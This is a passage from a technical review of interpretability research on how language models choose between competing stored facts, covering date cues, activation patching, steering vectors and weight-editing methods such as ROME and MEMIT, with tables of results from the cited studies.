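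A case counts as a conflict only if a date has already changed the preference, so the percentage is less impressive than it looks. A slightly different date cue failed in 19% to 39% of the cases, which is more surprising. Some of the conflicts are probably near-ties that almost any rewording could reverse. In the smallest model, adding the date switched 2.4% of all records from the earlier name to the later one, and the published rates imply that it switched about 1.9% the other way. In Llama, the figures are 7.3% and about 2.8%, so the date has a clearer effect there.

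The comparison is also limited to two supplied names. When the models generated text freely after the short date cue, they produced the later name in only 1% to 15% of cases. They often gave no name and continued with something like "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President".

### Where last-token patching starts to work

To find the layers involved, Hossain and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from the dated run into the undated run, one layer at a time. At the best layer, this changed the preferred name in 72% to 85% of the conflict cases. Copying at layers below a relative depth of about 0.6 almost never changed the preferred name.

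| Model (Hossain and colleagues) | Best layer | Changed at the best layer | First layer of the plateau (within 5 points of the best) | Relative depth of that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 23 of 28 | 72% | 22 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23 of 28 | 85% | 22 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 of 32 | 82% | 18 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 of 32 | 82% | 23 | 0.72 |

This method almost inevitably produces a late peak. Replacing the last token's vector after the final layer gives the dated run's prediction for the first token of the answer, regardless of where in the model the choice between names occurs. The rate probably stays below 100% because most names have several tokens, and the patch doesn't replace the vectors that predict the later ones. Llama's peak in its last layer is therefore not evidence that the choice occurs there.

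The layer where patching starts to work is more informative, because it shows when the last token first contains enough information to change the answer. The reported threshold of 0.6 is approximate. Mistral is already close to its maximum at layer 18, in the middle third, while the other three models plateau later, at relative depths of 0.72 to 0.79.

Even the first layer where patching works may not be where the model selects its answer. Suppose that a date makes the vector at "Tower" favour Rome by layer 10, and that attention heads carry this to the last token at layer 20. Patching the last token at layer 15 would have no effect, although the model has already selected Rome. The selection could also happen after layer 20, if the last token has received only the date by then and later layers still have to turn it into an answer. Patching would work from layer 20 onwards in both cases.

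In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found evidence of both processes. They used prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. By blocking attention to the year, they found that the subject's tokens depended on the year in the early to middle layers, and the last token depended on it from the middle layers onwards.

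They then copied the vector at the last subject token from a run with one year into a run with another. This raised the logit of the first year's answer and lowered that of the second, most strongly in the middle layers. The logits of answers for other years hardly changed. A general shift for the year, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of the effect. So the vector at "Ronaldo" already favoured the club he played for in that year. A patch at the prompt's last token would not reveal this step until its result reached that token.

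Niwa and colleagues tested the more direct route by transferring only what the last token's attention heads read from the year itself. This restored 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers. When they held the MLP outputs at the last token fixed, the transfer restored almost nothing. MLPs in the upper layers wrote the resulting preference, which is a good reason to include MLPs when looking for where a model resolves conflicts.

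The effects of the two routes were roughly additive, and most questions involved both. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the combined effect for questions about which office a person held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams. A date can therefore select between stored answers partly at the subject's tokens, by the time the middle layers have run, and partly at the last token, in much later layers. These results apply only to prompts where the year comes before the subject, as in the "As of" questions.

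### Steering at layers where patching fails

Hossain and colleagues also tried to change the answer without copying a vector from a dated run of the same question. They averaged the difference that a date makes to the last token's vector at the best patching layer $\ell^*$, and added a multiple of this average to the undated run:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}_q\,[\,h_{\ell^*}(q,c) - h_{\ell^*}(q)\,] \qquad\qquad h'(q) = h(q) + \alpha\Delta$$

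The vector $h_{\ell^*}(q)$ is taken at the last token after layer $\ell^*$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The researchers calculated a separate $\Delta$ for each kind of office, chose $\alpha$ on other examples, and tested the change on organisations and countries they hadn't used before. They then added the same $\Delta$ at layer 2 or 3, where patching had changed the answer in only 1% to 9% of cases.

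| Model (Hossain and colleagues) | Test cases | Changed by steering at the best patching layer | Changed by steering at layer 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 47% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39 | 54% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 71 | 32% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 36% | 36% |

Early steering worked at least as well as late steering in all four models, although only Mistral's improvement was statistically significant. On the full set of conflict cases, which includes those used to calculate the direction, early steering did worse in both Qwen models and better in the other two. The safer conclusion is that the two work about equally well.

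Patching and steering give different results because they add different information. At layer 3, the last token's vector contains very little information about the date, so copying it from the dated run has hardly any effect. The steering vector comes from layer 23 or later and contains the results of all the computation up to that point. Adding it at layer 3 makes those results available to every later layer. Successful steering at an early layer therefore doesn't show that the model normally chooses between the names there.

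The size of the vector may also matter. Heimersheim and Turner found that the residual stream in GPT-2 XL grows from layer to layer. If these models behave similarly, a vector from layer 30 is very large compared with those at layer 3. Hossain and colleagues compared their direction with a random one of the same length, but only at the best patching layer. The random direction still changed 18% to 31% of the answers, compared with 29% to 62% for the real one. In Mistral, the random direction changed 24% and the real one 29%. They didn't run this control at layers 2 and 3, so some of the effect there could come from any sufficiently large disturbance.

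Adding year information can also work without a direction learned from conflicts. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) took Llama 2's internal vectors for a phrase such as "2022" and added them at the start of an undated question. They tried single layers and several layers in a row, starting at layer 4. With this change, Llama 2 7B named Fumio Kishida instead of Yoshihide Suga as the current prime minister of Japan. Because the vectors are added at the start of the question, the model can use them when it processes the subject's tokens, much as it would use a date in the prompt.

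### Dates that change the question

All these results show that information about a date can change which name a model prefers. But if the dated and undated prompts are different questions, as they often are, the results don't show how a model resolves a conflict. For example, one record in the benchmark covers the change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012. Hollande left office in 2017, so neither name is a good answer to "Who is the head of state of France?", and a preference for Sarkozy over Hollande reveals little about outdated knowledge. Hollande is the right answer to a different question, "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?"

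The two facts are also compatible, since the two men were president at different times. Cavalli's two biographies give different universities at the same point in his life, and knowing the date would not settle which is right. The two studies may therefore be measuring different processes, even though both concern competing answers in the weights.

Hossain and colleagues also tried replacing the date with the instruction "Answer with the current, most up-to-date fact". The models then gave the later name in only 15% to 42% of the conflict cases. This low rate is hard to interpret. The instruction should help more if the models understood the question as one about the present and merely preferred an old answer, but it gives them no reason to choose the later name when that person has also left office.

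Other experiments suggest that some model components respond to dates whether or not there is a conflict. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found two attention heads in Llama 2 7B, in layers 15 and 18 of 32, that mattered for facts with a year but not for timeless ones. Removing both lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 29.7% to 25.6% for dated facts, but only from 61.8% to 61.7% for timeless ones. The model also became more likely to give an answer from the wrong year. These heads are in the middle third of the network, but detecting a date is enough to explain what they do. The small drop means that the model keeps most of its ability to use dates without them.

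*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) found that Gemma 2 2B responds to dates in even earlier layers. A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP that splits the MLP's computation into many features, each active on few inputs. They found 31 features that responded to years in general, mostly in layers 4 to 7 of 26. Reversing these features shifted the model from the answer it gives for a stated year towards the one it gives without a year. Reversing 31 random features had almost no such effect. The model therefore starts to process the date well before the layers where patching the last token works.

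The answer to an undated question also depends on what the model treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models for the current year and by checking whether they continued "In 2021 there" with a past-tense verb or with "is" or "will". In a small OLMo 2 model that the researchers had trained to use a date in its system prompt, stating a different current year changed the direct answer to that year in 94.6% of tests. The year at which the model switched from past to present or future tense matched the stated year in only 1.7%.

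For Llama 3.1 8B, this switch came at 2022, although its training data runs to December 2023. If the model interprets "Who is" in the same way, the earlier name may be correct for some changes of office in 2022 or later, as of the date the model assumes is current. This can't explain most of the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues found, which were most frequent for changes in 2020 and 2021.

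## Writing new facts at different layers

Steering changes a model's vectors for a single run. Weight editing makes a lasting change at a layer the researcher chooses, so it can also test where a fact is stored. If GPT-2 XL stores the Eiffel Tower's location in the MLP of layer 16, editing that MLP to place the tower in Rome should make the model answer "Rome", and the same edit at a distant layer should not. Edits at the expected layers do work, but edits at distant layers often work too, so it is unclear what a successful edit shows about where the fact was stored.

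### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues made their edits with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is the list of activations that the MLP computes between its two matrices, and the value $Wk$ is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. At "Tower", the key identifies the subject and the value contains facts about it.

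To place the tower in Rome, ROME needs a new key and value, $k_*$ and $v_*$, and a matrix that links them:

1. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that each end with "the Eiffel Tower", and average the activations at the last subject token. This gives $k_*$.
2. Keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model predict "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at "Tower". A second term in the search penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. The result is $v_*$.
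3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the layer's other associations as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys the layer already stores and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that $W$ is the matrix that brings $WK$ closest to $V$, measured by squared error, and then solves

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

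Write the new matrix as $\hat{W} = W + \Delta$. Since $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as possible, the extra error is just $\lVert \Delta K \rVert^2$, and the condition becomes $\Delta k_* = r$, where $r = v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the new value and the current one. With $C = KK^{\top}$, the method of Lagrange multipliers requires $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$ for some vector $\Lambda$. The condition then determines $\Lambda$, which gives

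$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

This is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. Nobody has a list of the keys a layer stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

A small example shows what the formula does. Take an MLP whose keys and values have two entries each, and suppose that the first entry of a value promotes "Paris" and the second promotes "Rome". Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, and let the Eiffel Tower's key be (1, 0). The MLP then outputs (1, 0), which promotes only Paris. If the search in step 2 finds the new value (0, 2), the gap is $r$ = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the edited matrix is

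$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The MLP now outputs (0, 2) for the Eiffel Tower, as intended. But the edit also changes the output for another landmark, with the key (0.6, 0.8). This key overlaps with the tower's by 0.6, so the output moves by 0.6 times the gap, or (−0.6, 1.2). It goes from (0.6, 0.8), which is fairly balanced between the two cities, to (0, 2), which promotes only Rome. The output for a landmark with the key (0, 1) doesn't change, because that key has no overlap with the tower's.

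More generally, the edit moves the output for any other key $k$ by this fraction of the gap:

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

In ROME, the matrix $C$ makes this fraction smaller for directions that many stored keys share, but it can make rarer keys move more. Suppose keys like $u$ = (0.6, 0.8) are very common, so that $C = I + 9uu^{\top}$. The second landmark then moves by only 0.09 of the gap instead of 0.6, but the landmark at (0, 1), which did not move before, now moves by 0.64 of the gap in the opposite direction.

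### Spreading an edit over several layers

ROME edits one fact in one layer. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, edits many facts at once and divides the change among neighbouring layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, set out its update for a single layer:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

$K_1$ contains the new keys side by side, and $R$ contains the gap for each key. ROME forces the new key to produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT fits the new pairs along with the old ones, so the result is a compromise between them. In the example, MEMIT would move the Eiffel Tower's output only halfway, to (0.5, 1). Researchers scale $C$ to choose how much weight the old associations get.

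To edit layers 4 to 7, MEMIT finds the vector that would make the model output "Rome" if it were added at "Tower" after layer 7. It then edits layer 4 to supply a quarter of this vector and runs the model again to measure how much is missing. It edits layer 5 to supply a third of the remainder, layer 6 to supply half of what is left after that, and layer 7 to supply the rest. If each layer supplies its full share, all four contribute equally. The success of such an edit is evidence only about the layers as a group.

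### Comparing edits with traces, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues used ROME to check their conclusions from causal tracing. They edited GPT-2 XL at different layers and tokens and found that edits worked best at the last subject token. Generalisation to other wordings peaked at layer 18, a relative depth of 0.38, fairly close to the tracing peak at layer 15. In their main test of 7,500 edits, the new answer became more likely than the old one in all of the original prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of prompts, down from 78.1% before editing. They took the match between tracing and editing as evidence that they had understood where the model stores facts.

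This match is between two averages over many facts, which can peak at nearly the same layer even if the trace of a single fact doesn't help predict where to edit it. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing results with editing success for each fact separately. In GPT-J, causal tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, then for a fact whose trace peaks at layer 18, an edit at layer 18 should work better than one at layer 6.

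They made edits at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For example, an edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. To measure the trace, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token. At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

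The regression described earlier, in which the choice of layer explained nearly all the variation in edit success, is less informative than it looks. ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer except the last, so most of that variation probably comes from the last layer alone. An edit there almost has to fail, because it changes the vector at "Tower" after the last attention heads have run, and the new information can't reach "in". Edit success varied so little among the other layers that the trace had hardly anything left to predict.

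Their other results show that this ceiling isn't the whole explanation. On paraphrased prompts, where ROME's success varied more, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation and adding the trace raised this to 30.3%, a larger gain than before but still a small one. The trace also added only 0.2 percentage points for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where a mismatch should have been easiest to see. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a different localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero.

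They then considered whether replacing a fact is too different from causal tracing, which restores a correct answer. They defined four more editing problems, some of them closer to tracing, and tried each with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. The table gives the largest gain among the four methods in explained variation when the trace is added to the choice of layer as a predictor.

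| Editing problem (Hase and colleagues) | Goal of the edit | Largest gain from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer given under noise likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the correct answer unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make the correct answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make the correct answer likely although noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

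Fact Forcing is nearly the same task as causal tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and intervene at a chosen layer to restore the right answer. Even so, when the researchers fine-tuned five layers, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variation, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 66.6%. Always editing the same early-to-middle layers would still work better than using the trace to choose them.

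### Edits at random locations

The results for GPT-J leave open whether causal tracing is flawed or editing is a poor test of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined editing in a case where the evidence for a location at first looked very good. They studied truthfulness, rather than a single fact, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

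They followed an earlier method that trains a probe on every head to tell true answers from false ones. It selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts each head's output by the average difference between its outputs for true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful. They also tried the procedure on 16 different random selections of 16 heads, which worked much worse and often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would probably have concluded that the 16 heads with the most accurate probes were special.

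Wang and Veitch then replaced this simple edit with the best one they could find, by training a small change at the chosen heads to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. The selected heads had done better earlier because the simple edit used the same activations as the probes, so it worked poorly wherever the probes did. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the full training on their own, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

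They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. This applies fairly directly to ROME, because it also searches for whatever vector produces the desired output. If the search is good enough, its success shows mainly that later layers respond to that location.

This result may not apply to single facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because truthfulness is a broad tendency that many components could plausibly influence. The single-head edits were also not entirely local. Each one added a fixed vector through one head, but the amount it added could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. And 19 of the 24 single heads did not match the full training, so location still mattered to some extent. Comparing edits at different locations can therefore be informative even though a single successful edit is not, provided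 that each edit is about as good as it can be at its location.

### Layer sweeps in newer models

Park and Jo tested whether editing works at the same layers in masked diffusion models as in ordinary language models, which predict tokens one at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and every token can attend to the tokens on both sides. Park and Jo compared two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, with ordinary models of the same depth, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Dream started from Qwen's weights, so those two are especially close.

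In all four models, causal tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with about the same confidence. Park and Jo then used MEMIT to edit a block of four layers at the last subject token, moving the block up one layer at a time. Across layers, the rank correlation between the strength of the tracing effect and the quality of the edit was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

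Poor tracing can't easily explain the low correlation for Dream, because two other methods, one based on gradients and one that removes MLP outputs, agreed with the traces at 0.98. The trace weakened after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept working well across a much wider range. When most blocks of layers give nearly the same success rate, their ranking depends on small differences, so a low rank correlation is not surprising.

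The 0.98 correlation for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues either. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so they could compare only average curves, as Meng and colleagues had done. Averages can correlate this strongly even if there is no relationship for individual facts.

Other results in the same paper show the difference between tracing and editing more clearly. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the trace was strongest at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded only 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token. Success also depended on how the researchers searched for the new value. LLaDA gave the new answer in 92% of cases when it was one token long, but in only 27% when it was four tokens long. For Llama 3, success fell only from 98% to 89%. The search had used an entirely blank answer, whereas LLaDA fills in a long answer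 step by step, so it also works from partly completed versions. When Park and Jo included such versions in the search and gave it more steps, success on four-token answers rose to 73%. They edited the same layers in both cases, so a failed edit can also be misleading about where a fact is stored.

The best blocks to edit were layers 1 to 4 of 32 in Llama 3, 4 to 7 of 32 in LLaDA, 7 to 10 of 28 in Qwen and 4 to 7 of 28 in Dream. Only Qwen's block extends slightly into the middle third of the network. Dream began as a copy of Qwen, but their best blocks share only one layer, so the best place for an edit may shift with further training. The difference could also be due to chance if several blocks are nearly tied.

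In *LSTMem*, a paper about adding memory to language models, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited each third of a more recent model, the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, separately. They trained small additions to the attention weights in one band of eight layers, rather than using ROME or MEMIT, and took eight training steps per fact. They wrote 19,086 facts into each band, in runs of 512, and tested each fact right after adding it.

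| Layers edited (Shi, Yang and colleagues) | Relative depth | New fact, original wording | New fact, other wording | Unrelated fact retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.04 to 0.33 | 56.9% | 51.6% | 94.4% |
| 9 to 16 | 0.38 to 0.67 | 63.2% | 60.1% | 92.7% |
| 17 to 24 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% |

The model recalled new facts slightly better when they were written to the last band of layers rather than the middle one, but it also got many more unrelated facts wrong. The damage may be greater than measured, since training explicitly protected the unrelated facts that the researchers later tested. Shi, Yang and colleagues combine the three measures into a single score, on which the middle band does best.

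The middle band did best because it offers a good compromise between learning and damage. This is only weak evidence for the middle-layer claim, since it doesn't show much about where the model would resolve a conflict between Paris and Rome. The sweep also changed only attention, while most of the other experiments changed MLPs. Results vary even for attention. Meng and colleagues found that edits to late attention layers made their model repeat the new answer without applying it to other wordings, whereas late edits generalised best in Qwen3.5-2B.

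### High layers and the last token of the relation

Two papers from the 2025 AAAI conference argue that standard edits miss part of the recall process. The first, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* by Shi, Chen and colleagues, points out that causal tracing follows the old answer, whereas an edit has to make the new answer more probable than the old one. The team used the logit lens to follow both answers in Llama 7B on 10,000 prompts before any edit.

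In the low layers, the old answer rose sharply in rank at the last subject token, while the new answer's rank barely changed. In the middle layers, both rose at the last token of the prompt, as if attention were bringing in every answer that fits the relation. Only after that did the old answer become more probable and the new one less probable. For the Eiffel Tower, the middle layers would bring in several cities, including Rome, and higher layers would make Paris more probable.

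Shi, Chen and colleagues concluded that an edit should change both the low and the high MLPs and leave the middle ones alone. They wrote 10,000 false facts into Llama 7B and measured a combined score for success, generalisation and preserved facts. Editing only the low layers scored 84.1, editing only the high layers scored 66.3, and editing both scored 85.9, so adding the high layers to a low-layer edit gained less than two points. The two changes also have to fit together. When the researchers worked out the low edit first and the high edit afterwards, the score was 83.3, lower than for editing the low layers alone.

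Liu, Liu and colleagues describe a different weakness in *Relation Also Knows*. ROME edits the vector at the subject's last token, and in a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the model has not yet processed the relation at that token. The edited MLP therefore adds the same vector whether the prompt goes on to ask about the tower's city, its architect or its height. When ROME changed the citizenship of the footballer Marco Reus to Britain, the model also gave British answers to questions about his wife and other unrelated matters.

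Their method, RETS, edits an MLP at the last token of the relation, "in", where the model can combine relation and subject. It does so much later, at layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, a relative depth of 0.75. They chose this position partly because restoring MLP outputs there had by far the largest effect after they added noise to the relation. This isn't very surprising, since the last token of the relation was also the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the answer. Their editing results are more useful:

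| GPT-2 XL (Liu and colleagues) | ROME | RETS | RETS without the subject constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer preferred, original wording | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| New answer preferred, other wording | 96.4% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| Other subjects, same relation, unharmed | 76.0% | 68.6% | 35.1% |
| Same subject, other relations, unharmed | 41.1% | 78.5% | 86.9% |

The side effects follow from the overlap between keys. Keys at "Tower" are similar across prompts about the Eiffel Tower, so an edit there also affects other facts about the tower. Keys at "in" probably have a lot in common across prompts whose answer is a location, so an edit there also affects facts about other landmarks. RETS limits the effect on other landmarks with a constraint that protects the outputs for a sample of other subjects. Without this constraint, the edit does much more harm.

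Neither position is clearly better. RETS preserves more facts about the same subject, but it generalises less well to other wordings and makes the model's text less fluent. Averaged over the four measures in the table, RETS is slightly ahead of ROME in GPT-2 XL and slightly behind in GPT-J. The comparison does show that edits at either token, at very different depths, can make a model output "Rome", with different side effects.

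### Why edits work where traces are weak

Shi, Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to tracing how the model recalls the old answer when the edit has to insert a new one. This could explain why tracing doesn't find the best layer for inserting "Rome". But if it were the main reason, tracing should be much better at predicting where to strengthen or erase "Paris". Hase and colleagues found that it wasn't. Tracing improved the predictions by at most 1.1 points for strengthening a correct answer and 0.3 points for erasing one.

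Unreliable traces may be part of the reason. Benz and colleagues saw that a change of wording can move the strongest layer for a single fact about the Eiffel Tower by eight layers, and this kind of noise weakens any correlation. But it doesn't explain why edits succeed at nearly every layer. If almost all edits work, there is very little variation in success for even better traces to predict.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers have contributed. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They think causal tracing does show which vectors carry a fact during a normal run, but that these may not be the best place to intervene. They also note a problem for their hypothesis: models usually work badly when their layers are swapped. Later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so the layer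 at which new information enters the residual stream should matter.

This difficulty can be avoided if, as Hochman and colleagues suggested earlier, an edit only has to intercept one necessary step in the processing of the subject. The edited layer then need not store the fact, and later layers can work normally on the changed input. This explanation fits the early edits well. It also fits the finding that the last subject token is nearly always the best position, since most of the processing of the subject ends there.

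This explanation is less convincing for late edits. In Llama and Qwen, the subject's tokens usually needed no further processing after the first quarter of the network. If GPT-J is similar, an edit at "Tower" in layer 25 of 28 comes long after that processing is complete, and probably after attention has already carried much of the Paris content to "in". Yet ROME worked there. The edit most likely made the Rome content strong enough for the last few attention layers to pick it up and outweigh Paris. ROME's search allows this because it rewards any vector that leads to "Rome".

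Both explanations are probably right, but at different depths. An early edit can stop the model from retrieving Paris at all, leaving no conflict for later layers to resolve. A late edit is more likely to introduce a competing answer that overrides Paris. The success rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking for traces of Paris inside the model.

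## Whether the old fact survives an edit

Researchers test whether an edit has erased the old answer or only suppressed it by trying to recover it with new prompts, changes to the edited weights or trained inputs. They often succeed. But some of these methods introduce outside information about the old answer, so the recovered answer may not have come from the edited model.

### Prompts that mention the old answer

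*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but goes back to the old one in another context. The researchers put one of three texts before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated many times, or a question asking whether the old fact is true. An example of the last is "Is the Eiffel Tower located in Paris? The Eiffel Tower is located in".

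The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct then gave the old answer. PMET is another editing method inspired by ROME. On plain prompts, each of the four edits made the new answer more likely than the old one in at least 94% of cases.

| Editing method (Xie and colleagues) | After a Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
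| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These percentages don't measure how common superficial edits are, because the researchers tested only prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit. To find those prompts, they took facts that the unedited model completed correctly and edited them separately with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which uses a second trained network to calculate the edit. They then pooled the prompts that undid an edit by at least one of these methods. They didn't use PMET or AlphaEdit to select prompts, so the high rates for those two methods do show that a prompt that undoes one kind of edit often undoes others.

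A bigger problem is that all three texts contain the old answer, so the model could be copying "Paris" from the prompt instead of recalling it. Models readily do this, as GPT-2 small did in experiments by Ortu and colleagues. A simple control would be to ask the edited model "Is the Eiffel Tower located in Madrid?" and see whether it answers "Madrid" as often as it answers "Paris" to the original question.

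### Late heads that bring back the old answer

To find the layers involved, Xie and colleagues copied vectors from runs with the extra text into runs without it. Copying from the earlier layers at the last subject token made the new answer less likely, while copying from the later layers at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

The logit lens showed a similar pattern. With the extra text, the new answer was weaker at the last subject token in layers 5 to 15 of 32, but it still ranked above the old answer. Attention heads in layers 23 to 31 added the old answer at the last token.

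The researchers then removed every head whose output, decoded on its own, gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. In models edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's final probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The heads clearly contribute to the old answer, but it was still more likely than the new one without them, so other components must contribute too.

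Xie and colleagues also split the heads' output matrices into simpler components and found that a few of these components decode to the old answer. They conclude that the heads encode the original knowledge. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they picked the components whose removal weakened the old answer most. A head that copies "Paris" from the prompt could produce the same result.

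Copying is a less likely explanation for the results of a second experiment in the same paper. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B to stop answering questions about particular subjects, then found additions to the prompt that made the models answer again. These additions didn't have to contain the answer. Heads that promoted the old answer were again mostly in later layers, and removing the components that supported it lowered its probability from 54% to 29%. The test used only 50 prompts about 26 subjects, and the training had changed the models differently from an edit.

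### Excess attention to the edited subject

An edit can also hide facts that it was never meant to change. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a GPT-J model edited with ROME to place the Eiffel Tower in New York. If a prompt mentions the tower first, the model tends to put the pyramids in New York as well. It may also give "New York" as the tower's colour. On questions about the edited subject that were unrelated to the edit, GPT-J preferred the correct answer in 80% of cases before editing and 12% after a ROME edit.

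The researchers traced much of this to attention. After an edit, some attention heads at the last token gave far more weight to the edited subject. The researchers then replaced the attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those from the unedited model. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the wrongly repeated new answer by 54% in one test and 90% in another, and made the correct answer more likely. The unrelated facts were therefore still in the model, partly hidden by attention to the edited subject.

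Wang and colleagues then modified ROME's search for its new value by penalising any attention head that attends to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit. In GPT-J, this raised the score on unrelated questions from 12% to 28%. The edit's success rate fell from 99.88% to 99.76% on plain prompts and from 99.6% to 96.4% on paraphrases.

### One mask for many edits

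Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that edits work because of attention to an unusually strong signal. To look for a set of weights that all edits depend on, they made 3,000 separate ROME edits and trained a single mask that sets chosen entries of the edited matrix to zero. Training favoured masks that made the old answer more likely than the new one, kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model, and removed few weights. They then applied the mask to 1,700 held-out edits.

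| Model (Holmov and colleagues) | Weights set to zero | Old answer preferred again | Same top prediction as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |

The mask also worked on ten kinds of relation that were absent from the training data, reversing 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama. A mask trained on MEMIT edits covered only one of the edited layers but gave similar results to the ROME mask. Keeping the ROME mask in place during new edits lowered ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

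The researchers propose that the edited MLP adds a very strong signal for the new answer at the subject, and that later attention layers pick up this signal in preference to the old fact. In their account, the old fact is still in the weights but no longer reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP raised the new answer's logit by 4.55, compared with the 0.13 it had added to the old answer's logit before the edit. In Llama 3.2 3B, attention added much more to the new answer in layers 19 to 21 of 28. The mask removed these increases but left the contributions of later MLPs largely unchanged, which the researchers take as a sign that those MLPs still encode the old fact.

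### Whether attention makes the edit work

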